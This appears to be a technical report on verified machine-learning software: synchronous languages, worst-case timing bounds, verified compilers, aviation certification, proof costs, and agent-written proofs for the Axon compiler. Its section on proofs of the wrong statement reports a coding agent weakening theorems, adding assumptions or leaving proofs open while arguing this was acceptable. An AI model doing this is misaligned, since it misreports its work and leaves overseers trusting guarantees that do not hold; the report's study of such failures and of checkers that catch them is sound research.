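Potop Butucaru and colleagues define R(ML)² twice, once for proving properties and once as a basis for running programs. They have proved that their basic evaluation algorithm matches the second definition, but they have not proved that the second definition extends the first. Their interpreter, mlrc, is a faster version of that algorithm, and the proof does not cover its code. Ordinary Lustre has a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but it does not cover `post` or CC-new.

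For machine learning, the most important proof missing from the paper is one about gradients, like TorchLean's theorem that backpropagation computes the true derivative. The paper shows training code next to the original network but doesn't describe in detail how a tool would generate that code from the network.

Programs can also pass every clock check and compute the wrong function. Several examples in the paper do so as printed:

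- One small network computes a ReLU and never uses the result. Its two linear layers therefore amount to a single linear function.
- The batch normalization divides by the variance instead of its square root. For the batch of 0 and 4, it returns about −0.5 and 0.5 instead of −1 and 1.
- A bracket has moved between two versions of the LSTM. If the layer's memory and all the values entering its gates are zero, the first version stores 0 and the second stores 0.5.

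These are probably slips in preparing the paper rather than errors in the team's software. Each wrong program still has consistent shapes and clocks.

Determinism doesn't guarantee successful training either. In the example with k and b, the targets come from the function (2i − 3)², and according to the paper, the parameters will converge to 2 and −3. But −2 and 3 give the same function. Whether a run reaches either pair depends on the inputs, the starting values and the learning rate, so a theorem about the language alone can't guarantee it.

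### What large models would need

R(ML)² describes how tensor operations fit together and imports the operations themselves. It assumes that each imported function is pure and terminates. A kernel with a data race can therefore make the whole program nondeterministic, and a kernel that waits forever at a barrier keeps a cycle from ending, even if every clock is correct.

The interpreter also gives every variable a fixed shape before it runs the program. This suits a controller with a fixed set of sensors better than a language model. A transformer that receives a whole text in one cycle is a feedforward network, and it usually normalizes each token separately, so it can be trained without `post`. But the program has to set a maximum text length and pad shorter texts to that length.

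When such a model generates text one token per cycle, it normally stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens. This memory grows with the text, so the program again needs a limit. In the paper, a window of four inputs is written with three `fby` equations. For 100,000 tokens, a programmer would use one array instead. The compiler would have to update the array in place, since copying 100,000 entries to add one token would be far too slow.

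Mixtures of experts raise a related problem, because the number of tokens sent to each expert can change every cycle. In the examples above, a single Boolean value decides whether an expert runs in a cycle. But a server that processes 64 tokens together might send 50 to the first expert and 14 to the second, then 20 and 44 in the next cycle. With fixed shapes, the program could reserve 64 places for each expert, but half of the 128 places would be empty. It could also handle one token per cycle, but accelerators are fast mainly because they process many tokens at once.

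Performance is the most obvious gap. mlrc determines at run time which equation to evaluate next. Potop Butucaru and colleagues expect most of the possible speedup to come from fixing this order in advance and passing the result to a compiler such as Google's XLA, but they do this only for individual functions. Compiling the whole program this way with XLA, which has known errors, would make XLA part of the program's trusted computing base.

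There is no evidence from large models. Programs written for the prototype CC-new compiler can express training, mixtures of experts, pipelines and reinforcement learning. As of July 2026, its developers still listed as future work realistic applications, efficient code and concrete evidence that the synchronous approach makes debugging and correctness proofs easier.

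## What do synchronous and static C versions guarantee on real hardware?

A Lustre program defines what happens in each cycle, but not how long a cycle takes. The compiler can accept every clock and still produce a program that is too slow for its sensors. According to *A synchronous rendering of hybrid systems for designing Plant-on-a-Chip (PoC)* (2015), a synchronous program is valid when the shortest time between two input events is longer than the program's longest possible reaction time. To check this condition, engineers need the worst-case execution time (WCET), a proved upper bound on how long a program takes on given hardware.

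### Why framework code defeats timing analysis

A WCET tool divides machine code into blocks without branches and works out how execution can move from one block to another. It also needs a model of the processor that limits how long each block takes. Ordinary framework code makes both difficult:

- The framework allocates memory for new tensors as it runs, and the time this takes depends on what the program has allocated and freed before.
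- Many loops run n times, where n comes from a tensor or a model file, so the code itself sets no limit.
- The framework picks routines through pointers at run time, so the tool has to consider every routine a pointer could lead to.
- Reading a number takes a few cycles if it is in a cache and many more if it isn't, and this depends on everything the processor read earlier.
- The operating system can interrupt the program at any point to run another.

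In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) timed several neural networks on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that runs Linux. They ran each network a million times with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for small devices. A network with nine connections took 0.027 milliseconds on average but 15.1 milliseconds in its slowest run. The slowest run of a network with 24,320 connections took only 2.3 milliseconds, so most of the delay in the smaller network probably came from the surrounding software, not the arithmetic. The paper labels these slowest times "WCET" (worst-case execution time), but they are only the longest observed, and another run could take longer.

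### Counting the cycles of one small layer

Static C code avoids most of these problems. The linear layer and ReLU of the small model from the first section look like this:

```c
static const float W[2][2] = {{1.0f, -2.0f}, {0.5f, 1.0f}};
static const float b[2] = {0.5f, 0.0f};

void layer(const float x[2], float y[2]) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float s = b[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < 2; j++)
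            s += W[i][j] * x[j];
        y[i] = s > 0.0f ? s : 0.0f;
    }
}
```

The compiler knows every size and reserves all the memory in advance. The outer loop always runs twice, and the body of the inner loop runs four times in total. Suppose that on a simple processor without a cache, the inner body takes at most 10 cycles, the rest of each outer pass takes at most 12 (including the slower branch of the ReLU), and entering and leaving the function takes at most 8. The bound is then

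$$8+2\times12+4\times10=72\ \text{cycles},$$

or 1.44 microseconds at 50 megahertz. For n inputs and m outputs it is 8 + 12m + 10mn, so a layer with 100 of each needs at most 101,208 cycles, about 2 milliseconds. The bound holds for every x.

A cache makes the bound much less useful. Each inner pass reads one weight and one input. If a miss takes 20 extra cycles and the tool can't prove that these values are in the cache, it has to add 4 × 2 × 20 = 160 cycles. The bound rises to 232, although a typical run may still take about 72. On some processors, a cache hit can make the whole program slower than a miss would, by changing the order of later steps, so the tool can't just assume a miss each time.

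### From Esterel to a racing car

Roop, Pearce and Monadjem (2018), in *Synchronous neural networks for cyber-physical systems*, defined neural networks in Esterel, a synchronous language in which programmers write commands instead of Lustre's equations. The Auckland team trained the networks, translated them into Esterel and then C, and ran them on T-CREST, a hardware platform built for timing analysis. Its processor, Patmos, has a cache that stores whole functions, so fetching instructions can delay the program only when it calls a function or returns from one.

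Esterel lets a designer combine several networks and ordinary control code in one program whose parts run in common cycles. The group later added enforcers, which change an output that would violate a stated rule. *Efficient compilation and execution of synchronous programs via type-state programming* (2025) explains that the compiler turns a parallel Esterel program into single-threaded C code, and that some methods for doing so produce a state machine whose size grows explosively with the number of parallel parts.

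In 2020, Pearce's team left out Esterel. Their tool, Keras2C, reads a network trained in Keras, a popular Python framework, and writes C code of the kind shown above. The code can run only that one network and needs no operating system. A compiler for Patmos translates it, and an analysis tool called platin derives the bound. These are the results for one Patmos core at 50 megahertz:

| Network | Connections | Bound through Esterel | Bound with Keras2C |
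|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9 | 0.82 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Adder | 15 | 0.49 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Rabbit | 576 | None published | 2.93 ms |
| Wolf | 840 | None published | 4.03 ms |
| Racing car, fixed-point | 24,320 | Not tried | 82.83 ms |
| Racing car, floating-point | 24,320 | Not tried | 3,235.39 ms |

Pearce and colleagues attribute the higher bounds in the third column to overhead from Esterel's compiler. They also analysed LeNet-5, an image classifier with 60,000 parameters, about 2.5 times the number of connections in the racing network. But its fixed-point bound of 752 milliseconds is nine times the racing network's, because a convolution uses each weight many times.

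The racing network steers a model car using laser distance measurements. The car drives at up to 2.4 metres per second on a track 1.5 metres wide with two left turns. Its controller must produce a steering command every 100 milliseconds, during which the car travels up to 24 centimetres. The bound of 82.83 milliseconds meets this deadline and leaves about 17 milliseconds for anything the analysis didn't include, such as reading the sensor.

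The guarantee applies only to the fixed-point version, which represents fractions as scaled integers. With floating-point numbers, the bound is 39 times as high and the car could miss its deadline. Pearce and colleagues explain that the timing of floating-point calculations is hard to predict on this platform. They publish no measured times for Patmos, so it is unclear how far either bound exceeds the real times.

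Switching to fixed-point numbers also slightly changes the function the network computes. Another team had analysed the safety of a neural controller for such a car, but treated the network as a function on real numbers. To combine that analysis with the timing bound, someone would have to show that rounding in the fixed-point code can't steer the car off its safe path. Pearce and colleagues call the C code functionally equivalent to the Keras network but don't prove it.

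The more predictable code was also slower on average. On the Raspberry Pi, the racing network averaged 0.98 milliseconds with Keras2C and 0.096 with TensorFlow Lite. Its slowest run was shorter with Keras2C, at 1.4 milliseconds against 2.3. Those 1.4 milliseconds are less than a fiftieth of the time guaranteed on Patmos, but nobody has proved a bound for the Raspberry Pi.

### From a Lustre program to machine code

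Timing analysis doesn't show that the compiled program computes the right values. For Lustre, a compiler called Vélus comes with a proof of this in Rocq. Spargo, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), in *The CoCompiler*, describe how it works. It first checks types and clocks and breaks the equations into simpler ones. It then turns each `fby` into a piece of stored state, puts the equations in an order in which every value is ready when needed, and produces two functions, one that resets the state and one that performs a cycle. For the recurrent layer from the previous section, the result amounts to this:

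```c
struct layer { double prev; };

void layer_reset(struct layer *s) { s->prev = 0.0; }

double layer_step(struct layer *s, double x) {
    double h = relu(x + 0.5 * s->prev);
    s->prev = h;
    return h;
}
```

For the inputs 2, 1 and 4, this returns 2, 2 and 5, as the Lustre program does. If the compiler placed another equation in the same node that uses `prev` after the assignment, that equation would read the new value instead of the old one. The proof rules out such mistakes for every program Vélus compiles.

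Vélus produces Clight, a dialect of C, which CompCert translates into assembly code. Both compilers are proved correct in Rocq, and together their proofs connect the Lustre equations to the assembly code. The trusted computing base still contains the assembler, the linker, the processor and the formal definition of Lustre. CompCert's theorem covers a program's results but not its timing, so a worst-case execution time (WCET) tool has to analyse the finished machine code separately.

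A proof about the Lustre source may also rely on an idealised machine. Garoche and Pesin (2026) give the example of a node that sums its inputs. A model checker can prove that the sum never becomes negative if no input is negative, but the proof usually assumes unbounded integers. On real hardware, the sum can overflow and become negative, and a correct compiler preserves this behaviour.

### Qualification and proof

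Airbus used SCADE, the commercial tool based on Lustre, for software on the A320. According to Garoche and Pesin, the SCADE compiler is qualified under DO-331, the aviation standard for model-based development.

Qualification means that the maker has documented what the tool must do, developed it under a controlled process and tested it against each requirement, and that the aviation authority accepts this evidence for a particular use. The customer may then skip some checks of the tool's output, such as reviewing the generated C line by line. The translation from C to machine code still needs its own evidence.

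Vélus has a correctness theorem that covers every program it compiles, whereas a qualified compiler has records of how people built and tested it. Tests can miss bugs. For example, tests with small arrays would have missed XLA's 8-bit overflow. But a theorem doesn't establish that the specification was right or that the team used the proved version of the compiler. An aircraft maker would have to document both for the certification authority, whichever kind of compiler it used.

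Tensors are hard to express in Vélus. Spargo and colleagues write that it accepts part of Lustre V4, and Garoche and Pesin list even the full V4 as having only limited array support. A programmer could give each number in the small model its own variable, but this would be impractical for the racing car's 24,320 connections. Calling an external C function for the layer would leave most of the arithmetic unproved. Scade 6, the current version of SCADE's language, fully supports arrays, so for now SCADE's qualified compiler is more useful for neural networks than Vélus, the proved one.

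### Larger networks on four cores

ACETONE, a tool for aircraft software from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, generates C directly from a trained feedforward network. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (*ACETONE*, 2022) designed it so that an inspector can trace each piece of code to a layer and the analysis tool OTAWA can bound the code's running time. The developers use tests to check that the C code preserves the network's meaning. For example, the instructions in ONERA's *ACETONE* repository describe how to compare the C code's outputs with those of Keras on 1,000 inputs for LeNet-5.

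*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that divides a network among several processor cores. A schedule fixes in advance which core runs which layer and when the cores exchange data. A core that needs a result from another core waits in a loop until that core changes a flag in shared memory. The loop has no fixed bound, so the team derives a limit on the waiting time from the schedule. For instance, if two branches of a network run in parallel and need at most 3 and 5 milliseconds, both results are ready within 5 milliseconds plus the transfer time.

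They tried this on a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with parallel branches:

| | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for the whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Bound for the part with parallel branches | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, part with parallel branches | 0.272 billion | 0.186 billion | 31% |

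The overall gain is small because two unsplit convolutions near the beginning account for 83% of the bound. Even at a billion cycles per second, the four-core bound would be almost 27 seconds per image.

The bounds don't apply to the chip used for the measurements, a Texas Instruments processor with four ARM cores. OTAWA has no model of that chip, so the researchers analysed the code for a simpler ARM processor. They also didn't precisely analyse how much cores slow one another down when sharing memory, and added a safety margin instead. In the measurements, loading the input took more than three times as long when four cores did it at once. To use such a network in flight, a team would need a timing model of its chip and a justified limit on this slowdown.

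### A stricter ONNX

ACETONE can read networks in ONNX. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard for stating properties of neural networks, ONNX still had no formal semantics in May 2026. Two engineers could therefore interpret the same file differently and both claim to have implemented it correctly.

The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is writing the stricter profile for safety-related uses. Cordeiro and colleagues called SONNX "still embryonic" in January 2025. It has since produced formal results, according to *Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, a member of the group. Other members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA.

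For each operator it covers, the group defines the mathematics and an implementation separately, then proves that the implementation meets the mathematical definition. A tool extracts C code from the implementation. For whole graphs, the mathematical definition lets independent operations run in any order, and the implementation fixes one. The group proves that this order is allowed and gives a definite result.

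The extracted C can serve as a reference for testing faster code, which is better than comparing two unproved programs. The profile doesn't establish how long a program takes to run, because that depends on the final machine code and the chip.

### What aviation rules require in 2026

Aviation software standards call for engineers to trace code to requirements, but nobody can explain why a particular weight in a trained network is 0.37. SAE, an American standards organisation, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* that developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for machine learning. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are now writing a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has separately published guidance in a concept paper.

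Neither gives general permission to fly neural networks. In March 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues described ED-324 as not yet published, and a paper from Airbus Helicopters in August still called it ongoing. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) reports that both documents cover only networks trained beforehand on labelled data, and only functions whose failure would be "Minor" or "Major", which excludes the two worst classes, hazardous and catastrophic.

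The draft standard separates the design of a network from its implementation. An exact description of the trained network connects the two, and the deployed program has to preserve the meaning of this description. Valot's team proposes four levels of exactness:

1. Level 0 gives formulas over real numbers.
2. Level 1 adds number formats and states what happens on overflow.
3. Level 2 fixes the order of all elementary operations and the approximations for functions such as exp.
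4. Level 3 fixes how the hardware carries out each operation, and requires bit-identical results.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition, so only level 2 determines it. Deciding between a fused multiply-add and separate multiply and add instructions requires level 3.

At the lower levels, the deployed program may return slightly different numbers. Let f be the true value, f₁ the trained network and f₂ the deployed program. Their mean absolute errors (MAE) on a set of test inputs satisfy

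$$\mathrm{MAE}(f_2)\le\mathrm{MAE}(f_1)+\max_i|f_1(x_i)-f_2(x_i)|.$$

If the limit on average error is 3 and the trained network has an average error of 2.5, the deployed program still meets the limit as long as no prediction changes by more than 0.5. This guarantee covers only the test inputs, but it works with existing compilers and doesn't require a formal definition of them.

### A recurrent network on a helicopter's computer

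*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) is the most advanced published attempt to follow this process. Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so crews rely on a cautious estimate. The team's neural network estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, each taken 25 times over about 12 seconds. The team assumed that a failure would be "Major", the highest class the draft covers.

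The network is an LSTM that reads the sequence forwards and backwards. In R(ML)², the language from the previous section, reading backwards would require values from later cycles. The helicopter software instead collects all 25 points and treats them as one input, then resets the network's memory before the next estimate. The team built the network in SCADE and generated C from it.

They also changed the network to make it easier to verify. A standard LSTM controls its memory with sigmoid functions, which need slow exponentials. The original version also used ReLU, which has no upper limit, so the team could not bound the intermediate values. They replaced both with a function that cuts values off at a fixed minimum and maximum. An LSTM updates its memory c by

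$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t.$$

If f, i and c̃ all lie between 0 and 1, the memory can grow by at most 1 in each step. Starting from 0, it is at most 25 after 25 steps, so it can't overflow on any flight.

The weights are in a separate data file, so engineers can retrain the network without changing the C code. The average error on test data must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. With at least 99% probability, the error over the whole operating range must be within 5% of the test error. The deployed program must return exactly the same numbers as the trained model and finish in less than a millisecond.

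Valot and colleagues check these requirements with tests, including timing tests on two existing avionics computers with different processors and compilers. Such tests can provide acceptable evidence for certification, but they don't prove that the software always meets its time limit. A proof is especially needed for the requirement that changing all 350 inputs by the smallest step the number format allows never changes the output by more than 0.001.

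### How far this is from a GPU

None of these projects gives a proven time bound for a GPU, a training run or a language model. Keras2C and ACETONE start from a trained network, and the helicopter software runs one without training it. R(ML)² can express training, but its interpreter determines the evaluation order of equations at run time, which makes a useful time bound difficult to derive.

The racing network is also far smaller than a language model. Its bound works out to about 170 cycles per connection. A language model with 8 billion weights typically uses each weight about once per token. At the same rate, the bound for one token on a 50 MHz Patmos core would be about seven and a half hours, even if the core had enough memory.

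Faster hardware alone doesn't solve this, because a WCET tool needs a model of the chip, and NVIDIA documents its GPUs' machine code only sparsely. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that aviation is only now moving from single-core to multicore processors and isn't ready for dedicated accelerators. For a small controller on an ordinary processor, static C is already a practical choice. For a large model, a system designer can instead add a simple, verified controller with a proved time limit, which takes over whenever the model's answer is late.

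## What does a verified subset cost to build and maintain?

The best-known figures for verification effort come from two systems that people verified by hand. One is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 lines of proof per line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools that a second project could reuse. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports 20 person-years for the proof that the C code meets its specification.

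The other is CompCert, the verified C compiler from the previous section, which took much less work. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports 50,000 lines of Rocq and four person-years. Those lines include the compiler, which the team wrote inside the proof assistant. In an earlier count of 42,000 lines, 14% defined the compiler's algorithms, 10% defined the languages involved, and 76% were proof, or between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler.

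The style of the code probably explains much of the gap. CompCert's verified parts are mathematical functions that never change data in place, while a kernel like seL4 constantly updates shared memory through pointers. In a machine learning stack, graph rewrites resemble CompCert, and GPU kernels are closer to seL4.

### The cost of changing a verified system

A proof applies to one version of a program and one specification, so changes to either can break it. Klein and colleagues recorded what this cost when they extended seL4's proofs to confidentiality, the property that one program can't learn another's secrets. The work took 40.7 person-months, and the new proofs accounted for only half of that:

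| Work | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Proving confidentiality | 20.4 |
| Making the specification deterministic and repairing the old proofs | 18.5 |
| Adding a new scheduler | 1.8 |

The middle row covers one deep change to the specification, which took effort equal to about 8% of the original 20 person-years. But the old proof also saved work, because the team could prove confidentiality for the short abstract specification and transfer the result to the C code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

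Amazon reduces maintenance work in a different way for Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. The production code is in Rust. The team also maintains a simpler model of it, written first in Dafny and later in Lean, and proves theorems about the model. To check that the two match, the team runs both on large numbers of random inputs and compares the results. In 2024, Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported that the proofs had exposed 4 bugs and the tests another 21. Engineers can make the Rust code faster without changing a proof, as long as its behaviour stays the same. However, the proofs cover only the model, and only tests check that the Rust code behaves the same way.

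### What drives the cost in a machine learning stack

Each of the roughly 200 operators in PyTorch's core set needs a definition, and a team that wants proofs about gradients or compilation usually has to extend those proofs for each operator too. According to TorchLean's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the project's compiler proofs cover a fragment of its models and grow "operation by operation". Writing 200 definitions alone would take only about a month of full-time work at the pace of the TrainVerify team, which wrote 40 in 32 hours.

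Supporting more number types and hardware multiplies the work, just as it multiplies the number of tests XLA needs. Proofs that treat the number type as a variable, as those in Kuiper do, can avoid some of this repetition, but not all of it, because tensor cores of different generations round differently.

Compilers also keep creating new kernels by merging operations. In a sample of about 200,000 of Google's production graphs, Cano and colleagues found that merged kernels containing a matrix multiplication had up to about 700 instructions, while those that worked on each entry separately had up to 5,900. A team can't write proofs for such kernels by hand as they appear, so it has to either prove the merging step correct once for all programs or check each merged kernel automatically.

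Someone also has to write contracts and hints. Lwin counted these for functions that VeriPy verified with both Dafny and Lean:

| Function | Lines of Python | Contract and hints | Extra proof lines, Dafny | Extra proof lines, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's check for overlapping pieces | 94 | 45 | 357 | 1,759 |
| Django's base-36 conversion | 11 | 9 | 27 | 106 |
| vLLM's padding optimizer | 17 | 12 | 0 | 266 |
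| CPython's time parser | 37 | 34 | 0 | 976 |

Dafny needs far fewer lines than Lean because its SMT solver finds many of the steps itself. But in Lean a small kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust a solver. The time parser shows how unpredictable the effort is. It is less than half as long as the PyTorch check, but its contract is longer than most of Lwin's others, and its Lean proof needs 26 extra lines per line of Python.

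New framework versions make some of this work obsolete. Some of Lwin's integrations store fingerprints of the source code, the proof and the libraries the function depends on, and require a new proof if any of these changes. This is safe, but a library update can require a new proof even if it doesn't affect the function. New versions of Python cause the same problem for proofs about a front end like TorchDynamo.

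### An estimate for 200 operators

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes 200 operators with one 50-line kernel each, for a total of 10,000 lines of code, slightly more than seL4 has. It also assumes that one person writes 10,000 lines of proof a year, roughly the rate the seL4 figures imply.

| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Separately proved versions of each operator | 1 | 8 (four number types on two chips) |
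| Lines of proof per line of code | 4 | 27, as for seL4 |
| Total lines of proof | 40,000 | 2,160,000 |
| First construction | 4 person-years | 216 person-years |
| Deep changes to the specification per year | 1 | 4 |
| Upkeep per year, at 8% of construction per change | 0.3 person-years | 69 person-years |

Both columns cover the same 200 operators, so the 54-fold difference comes entirely from how the team designs the code and the proofs. A proof that covers all number types and chips at once reduces the estimate by a factor of eight. Using the full set of 2,000 operators would make both estimates ten times higher, so a small core set is valuable. Neither column includes the compiler, Python code capture or communication between devices.

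PyTorch obtains the core set by splitting complex operators into simpler ones, which a compiler then has to merge again to make the program fast. The team therefore has fewer operators to verify, but it must also prove that the splitting and merging are correct.

### What users give up

A restricted language also makes extra work for its users, and Static Python gives one measure of how many will accept it. If a programmer turns a dictionary into a `CheckedDict`, which checks its entries, every typed function that receives it must expect one, so a single change can spread through many files. Another rule rejects a subclass that overrides a typed method without declaring its return type. Lu and colleagues report that by 2022, Instagram's web server had thousands of modules, of which hundreds used Static Python's types and only dozens used the strictest ones.

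Even with this limited use, servers running at full load handled 3.7% more requests per second, because the compiler can skip some run-time work when it knows the types. Lu's team also found that removing part of a type could make a program stop running even though it was still correct, which would surprise most Python programmers.

In other systems the restriction reduces speed or convenience. In early tests on a small set of programs, code compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than code compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler, at its second optimization level. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires the system to disable all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for events. Kuiper's verified matrix product is competitive in speed with NVIDIA's own library, though, so a slowdown isn't inevitable.

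TorchScript is the closest precedent for a verifiable subset of PyTorch, and PyTorch deprecated it in favour of `torch.export`, which supports more of Python. This suggests that developers value running their existing models more than a clearly defined language. But TorchScript required programmers to give up Python features without offering any proof in return, so its deprecation is weak evidence about whether they would accept the same limits for a guarantee. Many programmers accept JAX's purity requirement, also a serious restriction, presumably because they get fast compiled code and automatic gradients in return.

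People who can write these proofs are also scarce. Chatterjee and colleagues describe annotating GPU kernels as tedious, error-prone work for experts, who can't annotate kernels as fast as language models write them.

### Can AI systems write the proofs?

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a large test of whether language models can write verified programs. The models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to produce both code and proof. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between the languages, so the comparison is rough, and models have improved since. The benchmark also doesn't test writing the specifications, which is one of the hardest parts of a real project.

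Larger proofs followed in 2026. In June slides, the Lean team (2026) describes a proof by Ilya Sergey about the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use a piece of data in conflicting ways. The formalization has 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs, extended existing patterns and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

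The most complete example is Axon, a compiler for a small language similar to Fortran. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of its code and proofs in Lean in 34 days under one supervisor (Rinard, 2026, *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*). Of the project's 38,188 lines, 30,997 are theorems and their proofs. The project is nearly as large as an early version of CompCert, which took years to build.

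Axon has proofs for two translations, from source code to a simple list of instructions and from there to assembly code, that cover every program that passes some initial checks. The optimizations between these translations have no proofs, but each produces a certificate stating what must be true at each point of the old and new programs for them to agree. A checker examines the certificate, and a proof in Lean shows that the checker never accepts a wrong optimization.

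Suppose a loop sets c to 5 on every pass. An optimization moves the assignment in front of the loop so that it runs only once, and comes with a certificate that c is 5 throughout the loop. If the loop also sets c to 7 later in its body, the certificate is false, so the checker rejects it and the compiler keeps the slower program. Axon's agent made this mistake in an early version, and the checker caught it.

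This design greatly reduces maintenance. The checker took about 1,000 lines of code and 4,500 lines of proof, but engineers can then change the 1,350 lines of optimizations without repairing any proof. The agent suggested a new way of assigning values to registers and implemented it within minutes, making some programs run up to 1.85 times as fast. For a tensor compiler, whose optimizations change constantly, certificates look like a better use of effort than proving every optimization separately.

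Axon is much simpler than CompCert, so 34 days can't be compared directly with four person-years. Its language has no functions, only one-dimensional arrays, and only 64-bit numbers. The agent's training data probably included CompCert and similar compilers. Rinard, who supervised the agent, introduced this kind of certificate in 1999. He gave the agent hints when it failed to produce certificates for moving constants out of loops, and he redirected it when it kept trying to prove difficult or false theorems.

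On 24 numerical benchmarks, programs compiled with Axon took on average 2.18 times as long to run as those compiled with GNU's Fortran compiler at its second optimization level. Part of the difference comes from array bounds checks, which the Fortran programs lacked. Compiling the slowest benchmark took 103 seconds with Axon and 0.14 seconds with the Fortran compiler. For most of the lighter optimizations, checking certificates took about 90% of the optimization time.

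Rinard argues that the missing language features hardly matter, because agents can translate other languages into Axon. Claude translated the benchmarks from Fortran. But the proof starts from the Axon program, so it can't reveal an error in that translation. Graph capture has the same limitation, because a proof about the tensor program can't show that it matches the original Python function.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

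A proof is only useful if it proves what its users need. When Claude struggled with a proof for Axon, it sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof open and argued that this was acceptable. The supervisor had to catch these shortcuts and insist on the original goal. An unattended agent could have reported success on a theorem that guarantees much less.

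A weak specification can look convincing. Suppose the contract for ReLU requires the output y to be at least 0 and at least the input x. The correct function meets this contract, but so does the absolute value, which returns 3 for the input −3 where ReLU returns 0. An agent could therefore prove a wrong kernel correct. Adding the condition that y equals either 0 or x rules this out. A reader has to spot the missing condition, because a proof checker only checks the code against the contract as written.

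Other failures are easier to detect automatically. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on tools for large numbers of Lean proofs, warns that a Lean file can compile without proving the intended statement, because Lean lets users define their own notation, proof commands and axioms. One of its tools therefore compares the submission's theorems with the intended ones, which are kept in a separate file, and allows only three standard axioms. This would catch an agent that quietly weakened a theorem, if someone else wrote the separate file. Stricter checkers exist for submissions that use Lean's programming features to insert unchecked statements directly, which this tool would not catch.

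Checking the list of axioms would not have exposed the flaw in VeriPy described earlier, because the false statement was an assumption of the theorem, not an axiom. The tool has to compare the whole theorem statement, including its assumptions, with the one the user requested.

Axon's specification had a different problem, an inaccurate model of the processor. The specification defines correct programs in about 200 lines and models the processor in about 500. Rinard read both parts and found them broadly plausible but did not check them rigorously. One known mismatch is in the instruction that multiplies and adds in a single step. The chip rounds once but Axon's model rounds twice, so the proof treats some results as equal that can differ on the chip.

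### What testing found after the proof

A follow-up study, Rinard's (2026) *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, searched for such errors by running random sequences of 6 to 32 instructions in the processor model and on a real processor, from the same starting state, and comparing the results. In the first half hour, 82% of 8,200 sequences exposed a defect in either the model or the unverified program that prints assembly code. All of these failures came from a few underlying errors, and an agent fixed five of them.

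One error was that the model compared floating-point numbers by treating their bits as integers. This works for positive numbers but reverses the order of negative ones, so in the model −2 was greater than −1. A compiler proof based on this model can't guarantee that a program takes the right branch on a real chip. Another error was that the printing program ignored the register an instruction specified and always wrote to the same one. Axon had still compiled all 24 benchmarks correctly because they didn't trigger these errors. The five repairs did not fix the rounding mismatch.

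Another test printed random programs as text and parsed them back. All 13.8 million printed programs failed to parse at the first line, because the printer and parser used different formats for declaring variables. The mismatch is harmless in normal use, where people or agents write the text, but it shows how little anyone had tested the parts outside the proof.

The repairs cost remarkably little. Fixing the processor model and the printing program cost $19.19 at list prices for Claude, and repairing the floating-point comparison took 36 minutes, including changes to 24 lines of proof. The study also repaired 14 causes of rejected certificates:

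| What the agent changed | Repairs | Average cost | Longest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization or its certificate, no proofs | 6 | $5.21 | 43 minutes |
| Certificate checker and its proof | 8 | $14.66 | 79 minutes |

Repairs that involved proofs cost almost three times as much, but still far less than the 18.5 person-months for seL4's specification change. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because most of these changes were small and seL4's affected the whole kernel. The agent also sometimes gave up an optimization instead of extending the proof to cover it. In one case, it made the compiler skip a correct optimization because, according to Rinard, the benefit didn't justify the effort. Over many updates, such choices could make the code a verified compiler produces slower, though still correct.

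Rinard found no sign that the agent had tailored the code or the repairs to particular tests. A coding agent also wrote the testing system and the scripts that computed these results, so independent replication would be valuable. The study's strongest evidence is that new random programs stopped exposing errors in the tested parts after the repairs.

### Will cheap proofs make verified stacks practical?

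Supporters can point to a large drop in the effort that proofs require. Axon's agent produced about 900 lines of theorems and proofs a day. If it could keep up that pace on tensor operators, the work would take about six weeks by the low estimate above and about six and a half years by the high one, or less with several agents in parallel. The Lean team's slides quote Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptography library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Fast proof updates matter even more for machine learning, where a proof that takes a year to update would always describe an old version of the framework.

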